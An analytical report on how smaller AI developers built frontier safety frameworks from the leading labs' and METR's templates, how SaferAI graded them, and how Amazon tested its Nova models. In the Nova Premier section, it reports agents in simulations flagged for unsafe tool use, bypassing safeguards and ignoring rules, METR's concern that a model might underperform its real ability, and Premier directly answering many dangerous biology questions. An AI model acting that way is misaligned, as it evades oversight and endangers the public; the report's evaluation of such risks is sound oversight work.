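The date of the example is uncertain, but METR can't have finished it before December 2024, because it cites a paper from that month. METR probably wrote it before March 2025, because it links to the August 2024 edition of the common-elements report rather than the March 2025 one. G42 must have been finishing its framework in the same period. G42 may have worked from a draft of the example, or METR may have included in the example what it had learned from helping G42.

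In the other example, METR most likely took a phrase from Amazon, unless METR had first suggested it to Amazon. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) describes a model able to give "expert-level, interactive guidance" on chemical and biological weapons, and Amazon's threshold uses the phrase "expert-level, interactive instruction". METR's current text dates from August 2025, and even the older version it links to is from April, two months after Amazon published. METR says it drew partly on its common-elements report, which quotes Amazon's threshold in full.

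Amazon also drew on the Frontier Model Forum, citing one of its briefs for the definition of uplift, which researchers can measure in controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. It cites the same brief for the term "safeguards evaluation", a test of whether protections hold. Google DeepMind cites a different Forum brief, on the components of a safety framework, which METR also lists among its resources. Anthropic says that conversations with other companies through the Forum helped it choose which abilities to prioritise. The biosafety brief came out in May 2025, too late to influence any of the February documents, but it drew on discussions among companies that had been exchanging ideas for some time.

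### Were the frameworks copied?

Two companies' documents can be similar because one company copied the other, both took the same advice, or both followed the same instructions. Copying tends to leave long runs of identical words, or odd details that have no reason to appear in both documents. Shared advice is more likely to produce the same ideas in different words, along with some of the adviser's own phrases. If the companies were only following instructions, their documents should be similar where the instructions are specific and differ elsewhere. Drafts with METR's comments would settle the question, but the only evidence in the published documents is their acknowledgements and wording.

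Microsoft's framework, published in the same week as Amazon's and G42's, copies wording from Google DeepMind's. Microsoft reserves its highest risk level for systems able to "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". The same phrase appears in the version that Google DeepMind published nine months earlier. Both companies also describe secure workstations in almost the same terms, as hardened and tamper-resistant machines "with enhanced logging".

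Amazon's three thresholds share no run of more than three or four words with the leading labs' versions, but their label, "Critical Capability Thresholds", looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Amazon's three areas of risk also match the three misuse areas in the second version of Google DeepMind's framework, but that version came out only three days before the first date in Amazon's file name. METR's example for less advanced developers has nearly the same three areas. It also lists the ability to "discover high-value vulnerabilities", a phrase Amazon's cyber threshold uses with "new" added.

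G42's document shows more signs of having been combined from other texts. It has four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. Google DeepMind's first version had similar levels, but the second replaced the deployment levels with a general process, so if G42 took its structure from Google DeepMind, it probably used the older text. G42 also set a threshold for biological weapons only, yet its second level of deployment safeguards requires that even a determined user can't reliably get "CBRN weapons advice", which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A drafter could easily have created this mismatch by combining passages from documents with different scopes, or by choosing to make the safeguards broader than the thresholds.

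The wording of G42's framework most closely matches METR's. The framework repeatedly uses the word "hazardous" to describe capabilities, as does METR's example but neither version of Google DeepMind's framework. Both G42 and METR want tests to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", and both mention "agentic tool usage" as a way to do so. These phrases concern the one element in METR's list that the Seoul text did not ask for. Because the example's date is uncertain, they don't prove that G42 worked from it, but they do suggest that METR was the link.

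The clearest borrowed detail is the testing schedule in Naver's framework. Naver planned to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Google DeepMind had published a schedule with the same two numbers a month earlier.

The pledge explains some of the similarity. It asked, at least in part, for eight of the nine elements, so a safeguards section in a signatory's framework could have come from either the pledge or the leading labs. But the pledge's eight paragraphs do not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated research, and they do not tell companies to measure how much a model helps a novice. Amazon followed the leading labs on all of these, and G42 on most of them. Naver and Cohere signed the same pledge and produced quite different documents, so it is very unlikely that the pledge dictated the form.

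METR's advice fits the pattern better, since the two companies that say they had its help wrote the two documents closest to the leading labs'. This may partly be selection, because a company that asks METR for comments has probably already decided to write the kind of framework METR recommends. It is fair to say that Microsoft copied some of its sentences and Naver copied its testing schedule. It is more accurate to say that Amazon and G42 adapted the labs' frameworks.

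None of this borrowing was improper. Anthropic hoped that its policy would "serve as a prototype for other companies", and Google DeepMind argued that its recommended security levels would do little good unless the whole field applied them. Closer copying would have improved both documents. Amazon's would have gained a condition for halting development and an earlier warning on automated research, and G42's, which had no threshold for automated research, would have gained one.

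## How outside graders scored the documents

Outside graders found the smaller signatories' frameworks thin, and most of the leading labs' frameworks only moderately better. In the most detailed assessment, a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 24%, Amazon 18%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored lower than G42, with 20%. The median for the twelve companies was 18%.

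The scores are low partly because the study used strict criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from their accidents. G42's 24% ranked third among the AI companies.

### From 65 criteria to one score

Stelling and colleagues divided risk management into 65 criteria and grouped them into four dimensions:

- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and whether it has traced how each could lead to harm.
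- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued testing of models and safeguards.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and some criteria within a dimension count more than others. A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means that the document doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it covers part of it in little detail, and 50% that it covers it adequately but with important gaps. A document that scores 24% overall therefore mentions many of the right subjects but says little about them.

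One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the group revised them until few disagreements remained. The study publishes all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, along with the passages each score is based on, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
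|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Amazon's overall score of 18% is the rounded average of its four dimension scores (11%, 16%, 23% and 21%). Its 23% for risk treatment is the average of 38% for safeguards and 8% for continued testing and monitoring. Within safeguards, Amazon got 74% for its measures against theft of its models, the best result of any company, but those measures count for only 35% of the safeguards score. The strongest part of Amazon's framework therefore adds about three points to its overall score.

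The four smaller signatories rank in the same order as in METR's March 2025 count of template elements. But among the companies with all nine elements, scores range from Microsoft's 18% to Anthropic's 34%.

### Strong and weak points

Amazon and G42 did well on different parts of protecting model weights from theft. G42 got 90% for stating what its security must achieve at each capability threshold, the highest score of the twelve. Its document specifies the kind of attacker that each security level should withstand. But G42 got only 50% for describing the measures and 10% for evidence that they would be enough. Amazon got 50% for stating the requirement, 90% for describing the measures and 50% for the evidence. The last two scores combine into its 74%. Stelling and colleagues single out Amazon's use of formal methods, a way of proving mathematically that critical software behaves as intended.

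Amazon was much weaker on testing. It scored 0% for how often it tests, as did OpenAI and Meta, although METR credits all three with a testing schedule. METR checked only whether a document covered the subject, whereas Stelling and colleagues wanted a fixed interval, a second trigger based on growth in computing power, and reasons for both. Their criterion is more useful for checking whether a company does what it promised, but 0% is a harsh score when METR found a relevant passage in the document.

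Naver got 90% on the same criterion, second only to Anthropic's 100%. It took its testing schedule from Google DeepMind, which has since replaced its own fixed intervals with a promise of "regular" tests and now gets 10%. Naver also tied with OpenAI for the best score on board oversight, at 90%, because its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. But it got 0% both for security measures and for showing that its tests draw out as much from a model as a determined attacker could. Without that evidence, and without capability thresholds to compare the results with, Naver may not learn much from testing every three months.

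Cohere got 0% on all five criteria for monitoring what its models can do. These cover how thorough the tests are, how often they are run, whether they allow for later improvements to a model, whether outsiders review the methods, and whether outsiders repeat the tests. Cohere did better on more ordinary risk management. It got 75% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, the best score of the twelve, and tied with Meta for the best score on looking for new risks after release. It also got 50% for sharing test results, while G42 and Amazon got 25%.

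Cohere's total is low partly because its framework leaves out weapons of mass destruction and autonomous research as speculative, so it was bound to score badly on criteria about thresholds for those dangers. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere doesn't explain how it decided to exclude them or what would change its decision. This criticism is fair even for a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous, since the explanation would take only a paragraph.

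### How far copying could go

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies got on each criterion and combining these using the usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median. In principle, a company could reach it by adopting the best existing provision for each criterion.

The study treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five companies with the most capable models, but a company outside that group got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, Amazon or Cohere had or shared the best score on nine of those 16, although on three of the nine that score was only 10% or 25%.

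A company that borrowed only from the three leading labs would score lower, at most about 45%. Stelling and colleagues don't publish this ceiling, but their scores and weights imply it. It is two and a half times Amazon's score and nearly twice G42's. Amazon and G42 mainly lacked the detail under the template's headings. They couldn't have copied all of it in February 2025, because the study scores later versions of the labs' frameworks, including the one OpenAI announced that April. But Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had detailed rules on testing and governance that either company could have adapted.

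Copying would help most with governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because risk committees and audits have a long history in banking and nuclear power, whereas methods for measuring the risk from an AI model may not exist yet. On three criteria no company got anything at all:

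- Stating the largest acceptable risk in numbers, for example less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage.
- Justifying any departure from the risk levels that other industries accept.
- Promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

The last of these requires no new science, and any of the twelve companies could add it to its framework tomorrow.

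The 54% figure is probably a little too high. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select the cases where the graders were lenient. The best provisions also may not work together in one company, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice that works for one developer might not work for another.

### G42 above Google DeepMind

G42 scored higher overall than Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose frameworks it built on. Google DeepMind did better on three of the four dimensions, and G42's lead comes entirely from governance, where it got 38% to Google DeepMind's 12%.

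Under the study's weights, two promises account for about 3.4 points of G42's overall lead of about four points over Google DeepMind. G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board of senior managers to oversee decisions about risk, and it committed to yearly outside audits of whether it follows the framework. It scored 90% on each, while Google DeepMind scored 0% for a management risk committee and 10% for outside audits. If governance is left out and the other three dimensions are averaged, G42 drops from third place to fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta.

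Google DeepMind's governance score also depends on how much it chose to publish. The second version of its framework named three councils that could take part in decisions. The third, from September 2025, mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell from the document who is responsible, so Stelling and colleagues lowered the score.

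G42 has therefore told the public more than Google DeepMind about who makes its decisions and who checks them. This disclosure is useful and is part of what the Seoul commitments asked for, but it doesn't show that G42 manages its models more safely. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they may face less pressure to carry them out. A yearly audit, for example, demands little of a company whose models never come near a threshold.

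An earlier version of the study also included an argument on the other side. A safety team that lacks the influence to get firm commitments into a public document may also have little influence over the company's decisions. If so, Google DeepMind's vague wording is a bad sign in itself. Both explanations are plausible, and only evidence about what the companies did could distinguish between them.

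### How reliable the scores are

SaferAI's help with G42's framework is a conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose at the head of G42's entry. The grading criteria come from a February 2025 risk management framework whose writers included three of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray. G42 published its own framework in the same month. If SaferAI gave G42 advice along the same lines, G42 would do well even if the graders showed no favouritism. The study also lists as a strength that G42 named the outside collaborators who helped refine its risk areas, one of which was SaferAI.

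Still, the graders don't seem to have been lenient with G42. In a 2026 revision of the study, they lowered its overall score from 25% to 24%. Its score for internal audit fell from 50% to 25%, on the grounds that checking whether staff follow a policy is different from checking whether the policy works. Its score for handling incidents fell from 75% to 50%.

Publishing the reasoning also lets readers find mistakes. In the entry for Amazon, the graders credit the company with covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then criticise it in the next sentence for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks. They also correctly note that Amazon left out persuasion and loss of control, so the score of 25% may still be right. Raising it to 50% would add just over one point to Amazon's total.

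A more serious weakness is that some criteria miss differences that matter for the Seoul commitments. G42 and Amazon both got 25% for their policies on stopping work, although only G42 had promised to pause development. The study's criterion requires only a pause in "development and/or deployment", which is less than the pledge requires. METR's separate entries for the two companies are more informative about whether each kept that part of its promise.

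The review process gives some protection against careless scoring, but the reviewers started from a colleague's scores, which tends to produce more agreement than scoring independently. Small gaps, such as the two points between Naver and Cohere, therefore mean very little. The gap between those two companies and G42 is much more reliable because it appears in all four dimensions.

The study's largest limitation is that it grades written promises, not conduct. An earlier version also covered research papers and model cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and limits at release. Stelling and colleagues dropped these because they favoured large companies that publish a lot, and because a framework is a standing commitment while a model card describes a single release. This made the comparison fairer but removed most of the evidence about whether companies were following their frameworks.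 Stelling and colleagues concede that grading promises could encourage "safetywashing", in which companies write impressive documents for the sake of the score. They respond that companies have little reason to hide plans that aren't sensitive, and that a gap in the document often points to a gap in practice.

### Other graders

No other assessment covers these four companies in comparable detail. The closest alternative is a grading scheme proposed by Alaga and colleagues, which nobody seems to have applied to these companies. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and they published sample grades only for invented frameworks. One criterion is how likely a company is to comply with its commitments, and another is whether the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so. Both bear directly on G42's lead over Google DeepMind. The grades also depend on whether a company's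 effort is "commensurate with the stakes", so a short framework for a modest model could earn a better grade than it would from SaferAI. Alaga and colleagues suggest that applying the scheme properly would involve surveys of researchers, structured expert panels, or audits with access to confidential information.

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies' safety practices more broadly, including much that never appears in a framework. It is of little use for checking SaferAI's results on the smaller signatories. Stelling and colleagues say their work improves on such scorecards by covering all twelve companies "rather than only the top 5".

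Amazon has one earlier grade, 58%, from *AI Safety Policies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's rapid review of the safety policies that companies issued before the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its lower score later doesn't mean its policies got worse, because the earlier review used 42 practices that the government had recommended, an easier test than the standards of the nuclear industry. In 2023 the reviewers praised the physical security of Amazon's data centres and took off points because it offered neither outside audits nor more information for governments. Two years later security was still its strongest area, and it got 75% for sharing information with governments and other companies, so its written commitments had improved at least on that point.

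Little new grading of the smaller signatories appeared in 2026. The revised SaferAI study left the overall scores of Amazon, Naver and Cohere unchanged, and the Future of Life Institute's summer index included none of the four. The leading labs' scores are going out of date faster. Anthropic's 34% predates the third version of its policy, which no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues mention that version but do not score it.

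## Amazon and G42: what was done under frameworks built on the common template

Amazon has tested at least two models against the thresholds in its safety framework and published the results. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's committees and procedures at length but contains no results from testing any model against its thresholds. Outside graders had ranked G42 above Amazon because they were scoring written promises.

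### Amazon's steps from testing to release

Under its framework, Amazon takes a frontier model through four steps before releasing it:

1. Evaluators run "maximal capability evaluations" to find the most the model can do in three areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They use automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies.
2. They run a "safeguards evaluation" to find out whether the model's protections hold.
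3. If the model has exceeded a capability threshold, they report this to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the plan for extra safeguards, including how Amazon will measure whether they work, and must approve the safeguards before release.
4. Senior leaders review the results of the safeguards evaluation and decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon holds the model back until it has added better ones.

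Testing a model's full abilities means switching off the filters and drawing out everything it can do, as someone who had stolen the weights would. Testing the safeguards means leaving the filters on and trying to get past them. One test with the filters on can't do both, because if the model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability or a filter may have blocked it.

Amazon also tests models during training, and again before any major update that could make a released model more capable. It promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and to publish information about the tests for each frontier model launch, in documents such as the service card (a public description of a model).

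Amazon's framework requires a report to the three named executives only when a model exceeds a threshold. Amazon reviews every frontier model's results as part of the launch, but a result just short of a threshold need not go beyond that review. Outside experts can take part in testing, but the framework gives them no say in the decision to release.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable Nova model, on 30 April 2025, according to the *Nova (Amazon)* wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. Amazon explained in its technical report that customers could also use the model as a "teacher" to build customised versions of smaller Nova models. The detailed safety evaluation followed in July, more than two months after the launch. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and five colleagues, all from Amazon's responsible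 AI team, concluded that the model had crossed none of Amazon's three thresholds and was safe for public release.

The table gives the scores of Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) later added the scores for Nova 2 Lite and all the results on the Virology Capabilities Test.

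| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Answer 408 questions of the same kind | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the fix for an error planted in a laboratory procedure (108 questions) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols in its own words (800 samples) | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
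| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot complex virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Premier was only slightly better than Pro on factual knowledge but much better on laboratory procedures. The difference on procedures matters more for Amazon's threshold, which concerns whether a non-expert could make and use a weapon. Help with a failed experiment is harder to find than facts about pathogens, which are in textbooks.

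Amazon then brought in an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, which put 120 questions to Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that three experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 61%, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 of the 120 questions this way. The experts also scored each answer out of 10, and the direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for danger.

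Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That finding is much less reassuring than "safe for public release". Krishna and colleagues describe the analysis as limited and exploratory and promise more rigorous studies of later models.

The expert evaluation didn't compare people with and without the model, so it wasn't an uplift study as Amazon's own framework defines one. Expert graders can establish that an answer is accurate, but not how much it would help a novice who already has a search engine. The experts' questions also covered only biology. Krishna and colleagues report one multiple-choice test for chemical weapons and almost nothing for radiological and nuclear weapons.

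#### Cyberattacks

Premier did better than Pro on questions about cybersecurity but no better on forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Amazon counted only the challenges the model solved in a single response, whereas a real attacker could try as often as they liked.

Krishna and colleagues describe six of Premier's attempts in detail. Premier succeeded in one, which needed only standard tools to unpack a compressed program. In the other five, it worked out a sensible approach but didn't finish. A content filter stopped one of these attempts before the model could write the final exploit. In several others, the Amazon team suggests that safety training made the model withhold the last steps.

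They seem to regard this as good news, but for a test of maximum ability it would be bad news, because it would mean Premier was able to finish the attack and refused. It would be safer if Premier wasn't good enough to finish.

Amazon's own security staff did the expert testing. They tried to get Premier to help write malware that security software wouldn't detect, and to find flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source programs. Either the model deflected the more advanced requests or filters blocked them. Krishna and colleagues give no success rates and mention no outside review of this testing.

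#### Automated AI research

To test for automated research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks with limited computing power. In one task, Premier had to repair a language model with a corrupted component, and it submitted a version that crashed during scoring. In another, it had to rewrite a model using only a short list of permitted operations. The new version worked, but only about as well as the original.

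METR read the full transcripts for six tasks and rescored the submissions by hand. It found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR judged that Premier had not crossed the threshold, and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change that.

Amazon also ran a hundred simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal. Other models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored the rules. The judges flagged 32.2% of Premier agents and 17.4% of Pro agents, and raised flags in 56% of Premier scenarios and 33% of Pro scenarios. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex behaviour and report that none of it crossed a threshold.

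Amazon's threshold for automated research concerns replacing human researchers entirely, so a model could break the rules in every simulation and still fall below it. Because Amazon set no threshold for loss of control, a near doubling of flagged behaviour had no formal consequence. The report also doesn't describe what the flagged agents did.

METR saw no signs of sabotage, deception or cheating on the task in the logs it reviewed. But filters had been active during these trials, so METR recommended repeating some trials with the safeguards off, in case the model was performing below its real ability.

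Amazon did not fully carry out the first step of its own process, because filters were on during part of both the cyber and the research testing. This probably made no difference for automated research, where Premier was far from the threshold. It is harder to be sure for cyberattacks, because a filter cut short at least one attempt.

Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree the model is safe to release with its current safeguards, but the findings they report from those reviewers are narrower. METR judged only the threshold for automated research, and Nemesys examined only biology and reached a mixed conclusion. Amazon deserves credit for publishing the 61% figure and METR's criticism, since neither helped its case.

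### Nova 2

Amazon announced the four Nova 2 models in December 2025, and AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* page gives 2 December as that model's launch date. This time the company published conclusions under the framework at launch. The table's information on the availability of the other models comes from systems-analysis.ru.

| Model | Availability | What Amazon published by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | General release on 2 December 2025 | Conclusions at launch, then a detailed report |
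| Nova 2 Pro | Still in preview in mid-2026 | Conclusions at launch, with outside assessors involved |
| Nova 2 Omni | Still in preview in mid-2026 | Conclusions at launch, from less detailed testing |
| Nova 2 Sonic (speech) | On general release by mid-2026 | Not among the models Amazon chose for framework testing |

The launch document has one paragraph on each risk area. Amazon names the tests it used and concludes that Nova 2 is below all three thresholds, but gives no scores. It adds that its assessments for CBRN weapons were continuing. It may have meant the assessments of Pro and Omni, which were available only as previews, but Lite went on general release that day.

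Pro was the most capable of the four. By Amazon's account, it matched or beat models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on a broad range of benchmarks, so Amazon could hardly argue that Pro fell outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Amazon promised safety reports on the other Nova 2 models as they became generally available. But customers of Nova Forge, its service for building custom models, could use Pro and Omni while they were still in preview. Because the promise applied only at general availability, Amazon could give paying customers a frontier model for months without having to publish any safety scores.

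#### The study of 800 people

The January 2026 report on Lite is a clear improvement on the Premier evaluation. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the CBRN threshold overall. But it found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by extending its filters and watching more closely for related topics.

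An outside firm found a problem in an area that the Premier tests had barely covered, and Amazon added protections even though it considered the model below the threshold. This is the best public evidence that Amazon's testing can change a product.

However, Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the uplift, the number of participants who worked without the model, or the standard for a successful plan. Those figures seem unlikely to help an attacker. The report also gives no dates for the study or the new filters, so Lite's first customers may have had access before Amazon added the filters. At launch, Amazon wrote that deploying Nova 2 posed no "elevated security risk" from CBRN weapons.

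The word "overall" also needs explaining. Enough help with any one of the four kinds of weapon would cross Amazon's threshold, even if the average across all four were low. The radiological result may well have been below the threshold by itself, since a better plan is far from a working weapon, but one more sentence in the report could have made clear whether it was.

#### Scores that didn't rise

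Lite was far better than Premier at general reasoning. In the launch document, Amazon reports 79.6% for Lite and 56.9% for Premier on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores are 91% and 17.3%. But the two models scored almost the same on four of the five weapons-related benchmarks, and Lite improved much only on the fifth, which covers chemistry.

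Amazon may have kept dangerous material out of Lite's training data, which is one of the safeguards listed in its framework, or Lite may have refused questions that it could have answered. Only the first explanation would mean that the model is less dangerous. Krishna and colleagues don't discuss the matter.

They also mention that expert virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, even with internet access, but not the report's most striking result, which is that Lite (29%) and Premier (30%) both scored higher. Amazon published Premier's score about eight months after the model went on the market. Amazon's threshold refers to "expert-level" instruction, so a score above the experts' average called for some comment, even though a written test can't prove that a model would be useful in a real laboratory.

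#### Cyberattacks and research again

On the forty capture-the-flag challenges, Lite improved on earlier Nova models by 7.5%, which is three challenges if Amazon means percentage points. Most of the gain came on easy challenges, and the model often needed step-by-step guidance. Amazon then tested Lite on Hack The Box, a platform of realistic practice networks. Lite worked first alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally with a human partner. The testers saw only a marginal improvement in cloud security and none elsewhere, and concluded that the model was below the threshold.

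Those tests were more realistic than the ones for Premier, but Krishna and colleagues again mention no outside review of the cyber results. In one passage they also say the threshold concerns help to a "non-expert", while the framework refers to a moderately skilled attacker, who needs less help to become dangerous. This may only be a slip, since they use the correct wording in their conclusion.

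METR judged that Lite was below the threshold for automated research, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon calls METR and Nemesys "independent auditors", but METR didn't run the tests for this threshold itself. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities and to establish the longest time Amazon could have used the model internally before release. That matters because Amazon's promise to withhold a model applies only to deployment.

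Amazon wrote in the launch document that it had also run simulations of automated research on Nova 2, but the January report contains no results from them. The judges had flagged Premier much more often than Pro, so readers would have wanted to know whether Lite was even worse.

Amazon considers the results for Lite indicative for Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and runs on a customised version of Lite. That is a reasonable starting point, but further training can add abilities, and practice at operating websites could plausibly make a model better at attacking them.

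The January report still cited the February 2025 framework, and no later version appears to be public. Amazon promised to revisit the document every year and update it "as necessary", so it may have kept its promise by reviewing the framework and changing nothing. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon refers readers to its February 2025 framework and to the Nova Premier evaluation.

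### From Nova to Ergo

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring Premier, Omni and several other Nova models to concentrate on a single new frontier model. Omni will therefore probably never reach general release, which was Amazon's condition for publishing a safety report on it.

Constantin expected the new model at re:Invent, Amazon's annual conference. At the start of December, Amazon unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model for coding agents and professional work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026). Ergo is probably the model Constantin had described. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, took the conference announcements as a sign that Amazon still wants to do more than supply computing infrastructure.

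People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Many of the protections Amazon relied on for Nova then stop working, because its filters and monitoring operate only when customers use the model through Amazon's servers. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If a model like Ergo gave the same radiological help that Nemesys found in Lite, Amazon couldn't fix the problem by extending its filters.

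Securing the weights also offers no protection once a company has published them. The case for releasing an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on testing its maximum abilities with no filters running. If Ergo is a frontier model, the framework requires Amazon to run that test before release and to publish information about it in connection with the launch.

### G42's levels and its board

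G42 ties each capability threshold to two sets of safeguards, one for deploying the model and one for protecting its weights and other sensitive data. In the summary on its website, G42 describes four levels of each.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for models with minimal risks | No significant security risk, so G42 may release the model as open source |
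| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, and detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing and release in phases | Encryption, access that requires more than one person, and "zero-trust" systems that trust no user or device by default |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" for high-stakes models | "Maximum security measures" |

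Graded levels are useful because staff can look up which safeguards a model needs once they know which threshold it has reached. But the summary has almost no detail on level 4, which would matter most for a very dangerous model. The scale also lists red-teaming as a deployment safeguard only from level 3, although a company needs to red-team a model to find out how dangerous it is. G42 wrote in October 2025 that it requires both automated and manual red-teaming, so its practice may be better than the scale suggests.

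When G42 announced the framework, it named the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads it; the head of technology risk; the general counsel; and the head of responsible AI. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a team that builds models. At Amazon, the head of the team that built the model is one of the three executives who receive the report. All four members of G42's board are company executives, however, so an independent check would have to come from outside reviewers.

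G42 promised such reviews every year, in addition to internal audits of its governance. It also promised to publish a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". The National reported that there would also be internal transparency reports.

The company planned to introduce all this in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up the governance structures and basic security and define the capabilities it was concerned about. In the next six, it would expand safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After that, it would keep improving them and work more with outsiders.

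### G42's transparency report

The transparency report came out in October 2025, eight months after the framework, so the first phase should already have ended. G42 describes the report as the first in an annual series. It covers the company's whole responsible AI programme, including privacy, discrimination and staff training, and only a small part of it deals with the risks covered by the Seoul commitments.

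By then the governance board seemed to have become the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, with a remit that also covers other high-risk uses of AI. G42 doesn't explain the change or name the members, and it uses two other names for what appears to be the same committee. The committee sits below an executive council with authority from the chief executive. G42 had written the council's terms of reference and described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet started work.

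G42's approval process is quite demanding. Before development begins, a team submits a risk assessment to a review committee, which passes frontier and sensitive projects on to the frontier committee. If either committee finds the risk too high and the team can't reduce it, the project doesn't go ahead. There is another assessment before release, so G42 can stop a project at both of the stages that paragraph IV of the pledge covers. It is less clear who makes the final decision, because the frontier committee approves frontier uses while a separate responsible AI team signs off on projects.

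G42 had also set up a repository that tracks every model it develops from the design stage onward, including its updates, risk assessments and tests. So it should have the records needed to publish a risk assessment for a particular model, as it had promised, but the report doesn't contain one.

G42 comes closest to giving evidence about tests when it describes two public leaderboards. AraGen compares models on Arabic writing tasks, and MEDIC, from G42's sister company M42, compares medical models on qualities such as reasoning and clinical safety. Both are useful, and few other developers have done as much for Arabic. But neither measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, the two risks G42's thresholds cover. G42 also mentions newer tests on misinformation and security-related prompts, which it says are still being developed.

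G42's summary of its Seoul pledge mentions red-teaming, risk assessment and public reporting on what models can and cannot do. It leaves out the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks G42 can't keep below the threshold, even though the company's own framework contains a firm version of that promise. The summary also repeats the claim that the framework has a threshold for autonomous decision-making, but METR did not find one in the full document.

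G42 had not yet carried out the external audits by October 2025. It wrote that it "will conduct" them annually and directed readers to later pages for details, but those pages contain only general remarks about auditing, with no auditor, scope or date. This was not yet a broken promise, because the framework was only eight months old and the first yearly review was not due until around February 2026.

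#### Which models the framework covers

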